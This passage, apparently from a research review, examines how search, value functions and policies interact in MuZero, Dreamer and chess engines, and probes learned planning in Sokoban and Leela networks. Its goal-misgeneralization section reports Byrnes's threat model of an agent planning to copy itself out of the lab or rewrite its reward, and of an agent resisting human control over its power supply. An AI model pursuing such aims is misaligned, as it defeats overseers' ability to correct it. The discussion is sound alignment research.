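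Meinert and colleagues review later methods that learn such features without a task reward, including forward-backward representations. These can produce nearly optimal policies for many rewards from a few reward samples. The review also cites a proof that, in environments with finitely many states and episodes of fixed length, data collected without a reward can be enough to plan well for any reward chosen later. Most of this work uses a separate exploration phase. Continual-Dreamer, a successor to Plan2Explore, explores while it pursues a sequence of tasks, but its experiments do not test whether knowledge gained without reward helps later. Meinert and colleagues found no evidence of a single agent that keeps learning such knowledge and then uses it when a new reward appears without warning.

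### One model for many tasks

Multitask agents such as TD-MPC2 and Newt show that a single network can support many rewards if it trains on all of them. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) introduces ScaleZero, a single agent that plays 26 Atari games. Its mean score was higher than that of 26 agents trained on one game each, but its median was lower, so large gains in some games could have raised the mean even if the typical game didn't benefit. The paper attributes the higher mean to shared knowledge, such as how objects move, but says the games still interfere with each other.

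Atari games also differ in their images and rules, so a good average score across them is weak evidence about replacing one reward in one environment. A more direct test would be to train a model on many tasks and then give it a new one. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) provides a dataset that could be used for such tests. It contains 427 hours of video from 210 control tasks, with actions and rewards, and ten of the tasks are reserved for measuring transfer.

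## How much does search add after the network has learned from it?

Because MuZero's policy prior learns to copy the search, a trained agent may perform almost as well if it stops searching and takes the action that the prior rates highest. Removing the search doesn't lower a trained agent's score in the Atari game *Hero*, but in chess it can lower the agent's rating by more than a thousand points.

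### The loop between search and policy

In the key example, suppose the prior gives picking up the key a probability of 20%, but the search uses 30 of its 50 simulations on it. Training then moves that probability towards 60%. The next search from this position starts with the better prior and might use 45 simulations on the key, which raises the target to 90%. By then the policy picks up the key without searching, and the search can use its simulations to examine what comes afterwards.

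In expert iteration, search produces a better policy than the network's own, and training the network to imitate that policy makes later searches better targeted (*Finding the Time to Think*, 2026). The network learns little from positions where search only confirms its prior. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) therefore weighted the sampling of 70% of a chess program's training examples towards positions where search had changed the move probabilities most.

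Braun also tried a controller that gave each position only as many simulations as it seemed to need. For about the same total compute, these searches came closer to the results of much deeper ones, but programs trained on them were 60 to 100 rating points weaker. Many of the shortened searches stayed close to the prior, so the programs may have had little to learn from them.

Search has three uses in such an agent. It makes the targets that the policy imitates, chooses the actions during training (and so the states the agent learns from), and can choose actions after training. A network doesn't have to imitate search to benefit from it later. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) points out that any trained policy and value network can guide a search. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*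 (2026) did this with two-player game networks trained by a different method, and they played better as the number of simulations increased.

### Five versions of MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the three uses in 2020. They trained five versions of MuZero on eight tasks and scored each version on a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is full MuZero.

The simplest version, which looked only one step ahead to make its targets and always acted from the policy prior, had a median score of 46.7%, with full MuZero as 100%. Using a full search to make the targets raised the median to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Doing both raised it to 90.3%. Full MuZero also searches during evaluation, which accounts for the remaining 9.7 points.

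| Task | Search for targets | Search for data | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| *Hero* (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (a simplified version) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
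| Go on a 9 × 9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |

The last column shows how much of its performance a fully trained MuZero agent keeps when it stops searching. It keeps between 88% and 100% on six of the eight tasks, so the median describes those six well. The exceptions are Acrobot and Go. In Go, MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, when it used search, but only 40% without it.

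The other two columns show that good targets and good data are not interchangeable. In Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, an agent with one-step targets learned nothing even when search chose its training moves. On Acrobot, an agent that used search only to compute targets achieved nothing until Hamrick and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing observations. They concluded that the original model had been too poor for search to train the policy. On the five tasks where they tried the added loss, learning usually started sooner with it, but the overall pattern did not change.

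The agent can learn well from searches that don't look far ahead. Trees only two steps deep led to reasonable policies, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved performance in those two games, in *Ms. Pac-Man*, and on Acrobot, but reduced it in Minipacman. In another experiment, the search balanced promising and untried options only at the first action, then sampled the rest of each path from the prior. This worked as well as the full method everywhere except in Go. Short searches are probably enough because the value function at the end of each path already contains what the agent learned in earlier rounds.

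More simulations during training generally produced a stronger policy, although too many made it worse in many of the tasks. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, two simulations per move were enough to learn well.

### A planner that ignores the policy

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the planner in trained agents with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. It ignores the prior and selects the action with the highest value it has found. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search.

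Sokoban shows why this was surprising. The game has five actions, so with five simulations the agent evaluates each action once and takes the one that looks best. The agent did much worse this way than when it followed the prior without search. Performance also collapsed when an exact simulator replaced the learned model, so the errors came from the value function. It gave misleadingly high values to some actions that the policy would almost never choose, and a planner that takes the maximum tends to select those actions.

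MuZero's usual search largely avoids these actions because the prior gives them few simulations. He and colleagues found that the prior reduces the effect of the learned model's errors on the search, and here it does the same for errors in the value function. The value function is reliable only with a planner that makes similar choices to the one it was trained with, even though the code would let an engineer swap in a different one.

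### Why chess ratings don't share one scale

Chess offers newer evidence, most of it in Elo ratings. The Elo system predicts a player's average score, with a draw counting as half a win, from the rating difference d:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 100 points higher should score 64%, and one rated 400 points higher should score 91%. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every player would not change any prediction. Someone therefore has to fix the scale for each pool of players, and the same program can have very different ratings in different pools.

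Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) report in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that their network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. They suggest three possible reasons. Humans resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes avoid defeat. Humans and programs seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be directly comparable. Programs may also be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

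*CHSM8* (2026) rates the same family of networks on another scale, between 2,403 and 2,584 against the engine Stockfish. It ranks the version with 136 million parameters above the one with 270 million, which reverses Ruoss and colleagues' order. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a rating list for chess engines gave Stockfish 3,652 points in April 2026. Subtracting 2,895 from this number would not measure the advantage of search, because the two ratings are based on games against different opponents.

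Even ratings against a single opponent can be misleading. In *CHSM8*'s tests, a program called ChessLFM was rated 2,001 against Stockfish when it used search, but it lost its match against a model rated 1,890.

### Chess with and without search

Elo ratings are safer to compare within one tournament. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on it, with and without search. Searching with 400 simulations per move raised AlphaZero's rating from 1,777 to 2,470 and Leela's from 2,292 to 2,858. Replacing those simulations with a simpler method, which evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the best predicted value, raised the ratings by only 215 and 126 points.

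Their own network learned from Stockfish 16 instead of from its own searches. Stockfish assigned values to about 15 billion moves, and the network learned to predict those values. In the same tournament, the network scored 2,299 and the version of Stockfish it learned from scored 2,711. The network also had a little help from search. When both it and Stockfish rated all of the network's top five moves as almost certain to win, Stockfish chose among them.

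A more recent network plays better without search than Ruoss and colleagues' largest network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with 191 million parameters, trained on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions per move. The transformer reached a rating of 2,374 when it played its most probable move, and 2,466 when it compared the values of all legal moves. Monroe and colleagues set their scale by giving Ruoss and colleagues' network its old rating of 2,299. Leela's rating of 2,858 with search comes from a tournament with the same reference point, which suggests that search still adds hundreds of points. The comparison is rough because the two tournaments had different players and the Leela networks differed.

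*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that this network, without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. This is a strong result, but five games against one player are too few to establish grandmaster level.

Braun's program, from September 2026, shows a much larger gain from search. Its network has only 6.3 million parameters and learned entirely from games against itself, in 2.5 days on one computer with eight graphics cards. Braun then played the finished network against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search:

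| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, but even the last adds 137 points. Braun estimates that 100,000 simulations take less than five seconds.

The network learned from searches of 300 to 600 simulations, not from the deepest ones, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Interpolating between the rows of the table puts the program at about 2,820 with 600 simulations, so about 1,160 of the 1,593 points come from searches no larger than those the network had trained on. Imitation made the searches much more effective, but the network could not reproduce their results in a single pass.

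### Is search the right thing to imitate?

A network that learns from search may not be learning the best way to play without it. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) identify two problems in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. A move's share of simulations is only a noisy guide to how well it works for a player who won't search later. The training games also come from a player who searches, so their positions differ from those the network reaches by itself.

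When one move forces checkmate in four and another keeps a safe advantage, a program that searches should choose the checkmate, since it will find each of the remaining moves. Without search, Chessformer finds the whole sequence in only 77% of such positions. If a mistake would lose the game and the safe move wins 85% of the time, the network should choose the safe move, but its training target favours the checkmate.

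To correct this, Miłosz and colleagues trained Chessformer further on games it played against itself without search. They rewarded it for results and penalized it for abandoning moves the original network rated as promising. After about 2,000 training steps, the best version gained 17 rating points (±8) and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Its success rate on mates in four rose to 81%.

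This gain is small compared with the hundreds of points that search adds, and choosing the best of many versions probably exaggerates it. Either the wrong target explains little of the gap, or undoing its effect takes much longer training. The further training mostly corrected near misses. In 71% of the positions where the original network chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice, and the new version corrected 29% of these. It corrected none of the 390 positions where the right move had a probability below 5%. A search can still find such moves, because its scoring rule eventually gives simulations to actions it has rarely tried.

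By contrast, training directly on the answers to chess puzzles raised accuracy on unseen puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered the network's playing strength by 258 points. Miłosz and colleagues blame the drop on the training positions, which came from a fixed collection instead of the network's own games. Good performance on puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what search contributes to a whole game.

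### Paying for search in training or in play

Search during training is done once, while search during play takes time on every move. Braun estimates that training used about 100 billion simulations. At its deepest setting, the finished program would use the same number on a million moves, or roughly 20,000 games of average length. Using more computation for training therefore makes more sense for a program that has to play many fast games than for one that has to choose a few important moves.

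Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied the trade-off between training and search with AlphaZero-style programs for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Jones found that ratings rose with the logarithm of training computation, and that training could replace search during play at a predictable rate. Each further gain of the same size therefore required multiplying the training computation by the same factor. Search during play follows a similar pattern over a limited range. In one of Braun's tests, each doubling of the simulations added about 81 points.

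Better training can sometimes replace search. In *CHSM8*'s tests, search raised ChessLFM by about 310 points but made each move take 30 times as long. With only a single pass through the network, two of the *CHSM8* models were still 50 to 70 points stronger than ChessLFM with search, and a third was about even with it.

In Braun's program, more training could not always replace search. Late in training, the program gained only 3 points over nine hours, so continuing with the same method would have added little, but more simulations still made it stronger. Search could not fully replace a better network either. Braun trained a second network, with about a thirteenth of the parameters, on the larger program's stored searches. With 100,000 simulations, it reached 2,873, 241 points below the larger network with 10,000 simulations.

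### What decides the remaining benefit

Problem difficulty matters most clearly when success depends on several exact moves. Chessformer without search solves 99.9% of checkmates in one move, 92.6% of those in three and 58.0% of those in five. Many positions also need more search than the training targets contain. Braun's program chose the same move with 600 simulations as with 10,000 in only 72% of positions. On Cheetah, by contrast, the policy had learned nearly everything that search could add.

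A network's capacity limits how much of a search it can reproduce in one pass, and that capacity depends on design as well as size. Monroe and colleagues compared Chessformer with an older Leela network of almost the same size but a different design. Chessformer was 278 points stronger without search. When both networks guided a search in the full engine, its advantage was just over 100 points. The figures come from separate tournaments, but they are consistent with search making up for some of the weaker network's mistakes.

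Chess programs also have the advantage over MuZero of searching with the exact rules. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents up to 625 simulations, more search helped slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban but hurt in Minipacman. Across seven tasks, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 points below that of the normal agent, possibly because errors in the model had built up. Replacing the model with an exact simulator produced a median gain of only about 2 points. The score in *Ms. Pac-Man* more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the agent hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. Even a perfect model therefore does not make more search worthwhile if the policy is already good or the value function is wrong.

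One might expect search to help most in new situations, where a policy that has memorised good actions no longer works. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that Ruoss and colleagues' largest searchless chess network falls from a rating of about 2,750 to closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The pieces still move by almost the same rules, so a search could still calculate captures and checkmates correctly.

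But search also needs a value function and a policy that work in the new situation. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then scores dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, it helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. Their scores still levelled off far below those of agents trained on the new type of maze, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. The simulator predicted every new maze correctly, but the search still relied on values and action probabilities that the agent had learned in the training mazes.

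## Which part of a trained agent holds its goal?

An agent that applies what it learned earlier to a new situation may pursue something other than what the environment now rewards. This mismatch could come from its reward predictor, its value function or its policy.

Researchers use "goal" in two ways when they discuss an agent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it by behaviour, as the reward the agent appears to maximise. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Steven Byrnes) uses it for the parts of the program that make the agent prefer one option to another.

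### What each part does to a decision

The environment's reward signal comes from outside the agent, for example from a game's score or a person pressing a button. MuZero and Dreamer learn from it during training but don't use it to choose actions. If a designer changes the reward and runs the agent with fixed weights, the agent's behaviour stays the same.

The reward predictor estimates the reward for a single step, and the value function estimates the reward for everything after it. Byrnes uses MuZero to explain why a planner needs both. If the value suddenly drops during a rollout, the reward predictor shows whether the agent has just collected a reward or the value function is inconsistent. For example, if the value falls from 1 just before the goal to 0 just after it, a planner without a reward predictor would treat reaching the goal as a loss.

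The policy controls Dreamer's actions directly but only guides MuZero's search. The table shows what happens if a designer edits only one part.

| Edited part | Immediate effect in MuZero | Immediate effect in Dreamer | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's reward | None | None | New rewards retrain the other three parts |
| Reward predictor | Changes the scores of paths that contain the edited rewards | None | Recorded rewards overwrite the edit |
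| Value function | Changes the scores of paths that end in the edited states | None | Value targets overwrite the edit |
| Policy | Changes which actions the search tries most | Changes the actions | The policy returns to actions that score well |

Edits to the agent that work immediately tend not to last, because the training targets still reflect the old reward. A change to the environment's reward lasts, but it takes effect only through training, and old rewards in the replay buffer can delay it.

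In Dreamer, a designer could also replace the reward predictor, freeze it, and retrain the actor and critic inside the world model, much as Plan2Explore did for a new task. If the model is accurate enough, this changes the agent's goal without new experience from the environment.

### How much a short plan leaves to the value function

If the reward is the same at every step and the episode never ends, the first n steps contribute this share of the discounted return:

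share = 1 − γⁿ

With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, the first 5 steps carry about 1.5% of the total weight in the return, the first 15 carry about 4.4%, and it takes 231 steps to reach half. MuZero trains its model on five-step rollouts, but its search can go deeper. Even if all 50 of its Atari simulations extended a single path, that path would cover only 14% of the weight at this discount, and the value function would have to supply the rest of the return.

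In Dreamer's 15-step rollouts, predicted rewards contribute about 3.2% of the return from the first imagined state. This is slightly less than the formula suggests, because the return also includes the critic's estimates at intermediate steps.

These shares matter when the reward changes. Suppose an agent can enter region A, which has always paid 1 per step, or region B, which pays 0.9. Their values are 333 and 300. Now A stops paying, and the designer corrects the reward predictor but not the value function. A five-step plan for A scores

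0 + 0.997⁵ × 333 ≈ 328

The plan for B still scores 300, so the planner chooses the region that gives no reward. It would have to plan 36 steps ahead for B to score higher.

The reward predictor has more influence in other cases. If only 100 steps remain, the first 5 contribute 5.7% of the return and the first 15 contribute 17%. A large reward within the plan can also outweigh everything after it. And if two plans end in the same state, their final values cancel out, so the choice between them depends only on the predicted rewards. The value function's share of the return therefore doesn't always match its influence on which plan the agent chooses.

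### When the actor and critic learn different goals

Langosco and colleagues tested whether a policy and its critic generalise in the same way. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic method with no world model or planner. In the Procgen game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

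Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's values were much higher at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference.

The reward was for the coin, but the critic gave its highest values next to the end wall. When that wall was made permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. An actor that pursued the states its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

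The critic's estimates fitted the training levels, where an agent next to the wall was always next to the coin. Neither network had trained on the space beyond the wall, so the actor may just have continued a habit there. Langosco and colleagues test for this formally by comparing how well a path fits the pursuit of some reward with how well it fits an unoptimised policy. In a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that went to the goal's old location, but only 7% for one that got stuck after starting somewhere new. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

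This result is most relevant to Dreamer, which also acts without using its critic. Even a correct critic would not guarantee that the actor had learned the same goal. MuZero's search uses the value function, so MuZero might have turned back to the wall, which would still be the wrong goal.

More varied training helped. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which learned to find cheese in the top right corner, needed more variety. They kept relying on the cheese's location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

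Another of their games shows how a value function could be wrong even if the reward predictor is right. The agent needs a key to open each chest, and only chests give a reward. It was trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were useless.

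*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the keys in this game as instrumentally valuable because they are useful only for opening chests. A correct value function therefore assigns a high value to a needed key and zero to a spare one, while a correct reward predictor assigns zero to both. Levels with few keys provide little training in telling needed keys from spare ones.

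### Byrnes: the agent acts on its learned values

Byrnes thinks a powerful agent could pursue the wrong goal for a similar reason. An agent cannot observe the reward for a situation it has only imagined, so it has to judge new plans with its learned value function. In the 2025 post *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that training brings the value function closer to the true reward, but that the two will differ in unfamiliar situations, which is where inventive plans lead. The reward can correct the value function after the agent has carried out a plan, but that may be too late if the agent planned to copy itself out of the lab or rewrite its own reward function.

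Byrnes's main example is a person who avoids an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an addiction even take medication that makes the drug less rewarding, which changes the reward to match their values.

*My AGI Threat Model* gives several reasons why an agent's values may diverge from its rewards. The same history of rewards can fit different goals, such as avoiding lies and avoiding getting caught lying. The learning algorithm may also credit the wrong cause for a reward. The agent's concepts can change too. For example, an agent that values "what the user wants" may start with a simple idea of human psychology, then learn that people have conflicting wants, which leaves its goal unclear.

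Byrnes concludes that an agent need not want reward itself. Once a concept predicts the reward well, little prediction error remains to attach value to the reward signal. An agent could still learn to seek the signal, which is called wireheading, but Byrnes considers this only one possibility.

There are good objections to parts of this account. *Reward Function Design* treats the learned reward model and the value function as the same thing, but MuZero and Dreamer train them separately, and Byrnes's own earlier post distinguishes them. The value function should be compared with the expected sum of future rewards, because value can differ from reward without being wrong, as the needed key shows. Byrnes also assumes an agent that keeps learning after deployment and invents long plans, which goes well beyond what MuZero and Dreamer do. CoinRun is evidence that learned values can diverge from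 reward, but not that agents will form the more dangerous plans Byrnes predicts.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, another of Byrnes's 2025 posts, argues that more training is not a complete solution because it fits the agent's values more closely to the reward function, including any mistakes the designer made in writing it. One alternative is to find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the agent's model, give it a very high value by hand, and block updates that would weaken it. This would prevent training from overwriting the edit, but also from correcting the value if the concept's meaning later changed. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about this plan since proposing a version of it in 2023.

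### LeCun: a cost that training cannot change

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent in which part of the goal is hard-wired. The agent tries to keep a cost C low in the states it expects to reach:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which training cannot change. For a robot, its terms might measure physical damage, a low battery or pain in nearby people. TC is a trainable critic that predicts later intrinsic costs, so the agent doesn't have to simulate far into the future. In the simplest version, the critic learns by reducing ‖IC(s at a later time) − TC(s now)‖² on stored states. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v for the current task. The agent can plan with its world model or act directly from a policy trained to imitate its plans.

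LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Another advantage over a learned reward predictor is that the cost function is known, so the agent can calculate the cost of an imagined state without first experiencing it, as *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) points out. Byrnes's agent cannot do this. LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risks from AI agents, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026).

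However, a fixed formula can give different results if its inputs change. The intrinsic cost takes its inputs from the perception module and the world model, which are both learned. If training changes how they represent a person in pain, the formula may no longer detect the pain. The configurator could also nearly eliminate a term by setting its weight close to zero. The critic and policy are learned too, so they could disagree as they did in CoinRun.

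Byrnes's 2023 reply, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, focuses on what the fixed cost should contain. LeCun mentions empathy only briefly, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation in which people rate video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, and the designers train a network on the ratings and freeze it. This network has to generalise to scenes that nobody rated, and the critic to plans that nobody has tried. The planner makes both problems harder because searching for low predicted costs also finds plans that are wrongly scored as low-cost. For example, the agent might discover that a video with strange textures gets a better score than any real happy person.

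Byrnes also worries about the simpler cost terms, because an agent that must avoid running out of power has a reason to stop people from controlling its electricity supply. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply named after LeCun's hierarchical world model, concedes that the design is not provably safe, but says the same of training on human feedback and other practical approaches. The comparison is a fair objection to singling out LeCun's design, but it doesn't supply the missing cost function.

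### What an explicit reward component guarantees

An overseer can inspect an explicit reward component and, in agents that plan before acting, use it to directly control how the planner scores rewards within its planning horizon. The component does not determine the agent's goal beyond that horizon. For example, a CoinRun agent could have a perfect model, a hard-wired reward that always recognises the coin, and a critic that still rates the wall as if the coin were there. If the agent plans 15 steps ahead and the wall is 40 steps to the right, the critic can still steer it towards the wall.

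If the coin is 5 steps to the left, going to it scores 10 × 0.997⁴, or 9.88, while going to the wall scores 8.89, so the agent takes the coin. If the coin is 20 steps to the left, no plan reaches it, and the agent runs to the wall. An observer would infer two different goals, even though the agent's components are the same in both cases.

A learned reward predictor might fail even when the coin is close, because in the original training levels "next to the end wall" predicts the reward as well as "next to the coin" does. An overseer could check whether the value function and the reward predictor disagree by comparing v(s) with the predicted reward plus γv(s′), but would find no problem if both had learned to rely on the wall.

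Planning further ahead reduces the influence of a wrong value function, because the planner multiplies the value at step n, where planning ends, by γⁿ. At a discount of 0.997, it takes 231 steps to halve the effect of an error, and the world model has to stay accurate throughout. At a discount of 0.9, 7 steps are enough, but the agent then gives little weight to anything more than a few dozen steps away.

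## Do networks without separate parts learn models and planning?

MuZero and Dreamer have built-in world models. A single network trained only to choose good actions does not, but it could still learn to work out where its actions lead. Researchers have looked for this kind of learned planning mainly in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and in chess. Both games often require several exact moves in a row, and the correct moves are easy to check.

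### A Sokoban agent without a planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to play Sokoban. This memory, or hidden state, is laid out like the puzzle, with a set of numbers for each square. In the main version of the agent, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), the hidden state passes through three layers three times before every move. Each pass through all three layers is called a tick. The network then outputs action probabilities and a value that is used only in training. The researchers used a standard actor-critic method, with no loss for predicting the next state, and the program contains no search.

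Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. An agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to compute. After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an earlier agent designed to simulate future steps. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, without the map-like memory, did not improve with the extra time.

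These results don't show what the network computes, because a large collection of good rules of thumb might also generalise well. Extra ticks might help the network apply them.

### Reading plans from the hidden state

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of a DRC agent trained for 250 million steps. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

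Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, recording the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each record can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers took them from complete episodes.

They then trained probes, which were linear classifiers, to predict the answer for a square from the 32 numbers that a layer stores there. A probe might compute the answer itself rather than read it from the network, so they also trained baseline probes on the raw puzzle. The hidden-state probes did far better. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input barely helped the hidden-state probes but greatly helped the baselines, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan on the square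 it concerns.

The plans also improved as the network computed. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes. Over those steps, the probes became steadily better at predicting what the agent would do later. In some levels, the decoded plan first had a box following a blocked route, then changed to a longer route that worked. In others, the network changed which box would go to which target.

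The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel version of bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. MuZero's tree search only runs forwards. The evidence for this resemblance, and for the evaluation of plans, comes from examples rather than measurements across many levels.

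### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. Training a probe produces a vector for each answer, and adding that vector to a square's hidden state should make the network represent that answer there. They designed levels with a short and a long route, added "never" along the short route and added the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box. The table compares the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar size:

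| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network's preference for the short route. The difference is still large, especially in the last layer. After the edits, the probes also decoded a new plan that followed the long route.

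The plans appeared at about the same point in training as the benefit from extra thinking time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that in another DRC agent this benefit appeared within 70 million steps. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve those without extra time.

### How the network builds a route

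Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan can be read without probes. Their DRC network has 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, the numbers represent planned movements. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

They then traced how the network's weights build a route:

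1. The encoder activates path channels near the boxes and targets.
2. Weights called plan extension kernels spread this activation one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Other kernels turn corners, but they are weaker, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can take over.
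4. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, so they are part of a transition model, although no loss trained the network to learn one.

Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 puzzles. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks.

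The path channels also work partly like a value function, because targets raise their numbers, obstacles lower them, and the network follows the higher ones. But the numbers don't fall with the length of a route, even though every step slightly reduces the agent's reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

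The paper concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and that its learned values differ harmlessly from the training reward. Whether the label fits depends on how much reasoning the definition requires. The mechanism is well supported, and it combines roles that MuZero assigns to separate functions. The kernels encode the movement rules and carry out the search, while the path channels store the plan and the preferences between routes.

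The network's design probably made this easier to learn. Its memory is already laid out like the puzzle, and each kernel covers a square and its neighbours, which is as far as one push can move a box. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

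### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests for planning in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that was not built for planning research. Leela normally combines a network with tree search, but the paper studies its policy network without the search. The network is a transformer that processes each of the 64 squares as a separate unit, much as a language model processes words.

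They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the square h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. Then they copied the internal numbers for one square, at one layer, from the second run into the first. Doing this in layer 10 to the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move by the same factor as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Even the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

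They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting this single connection to zero had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could predict the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

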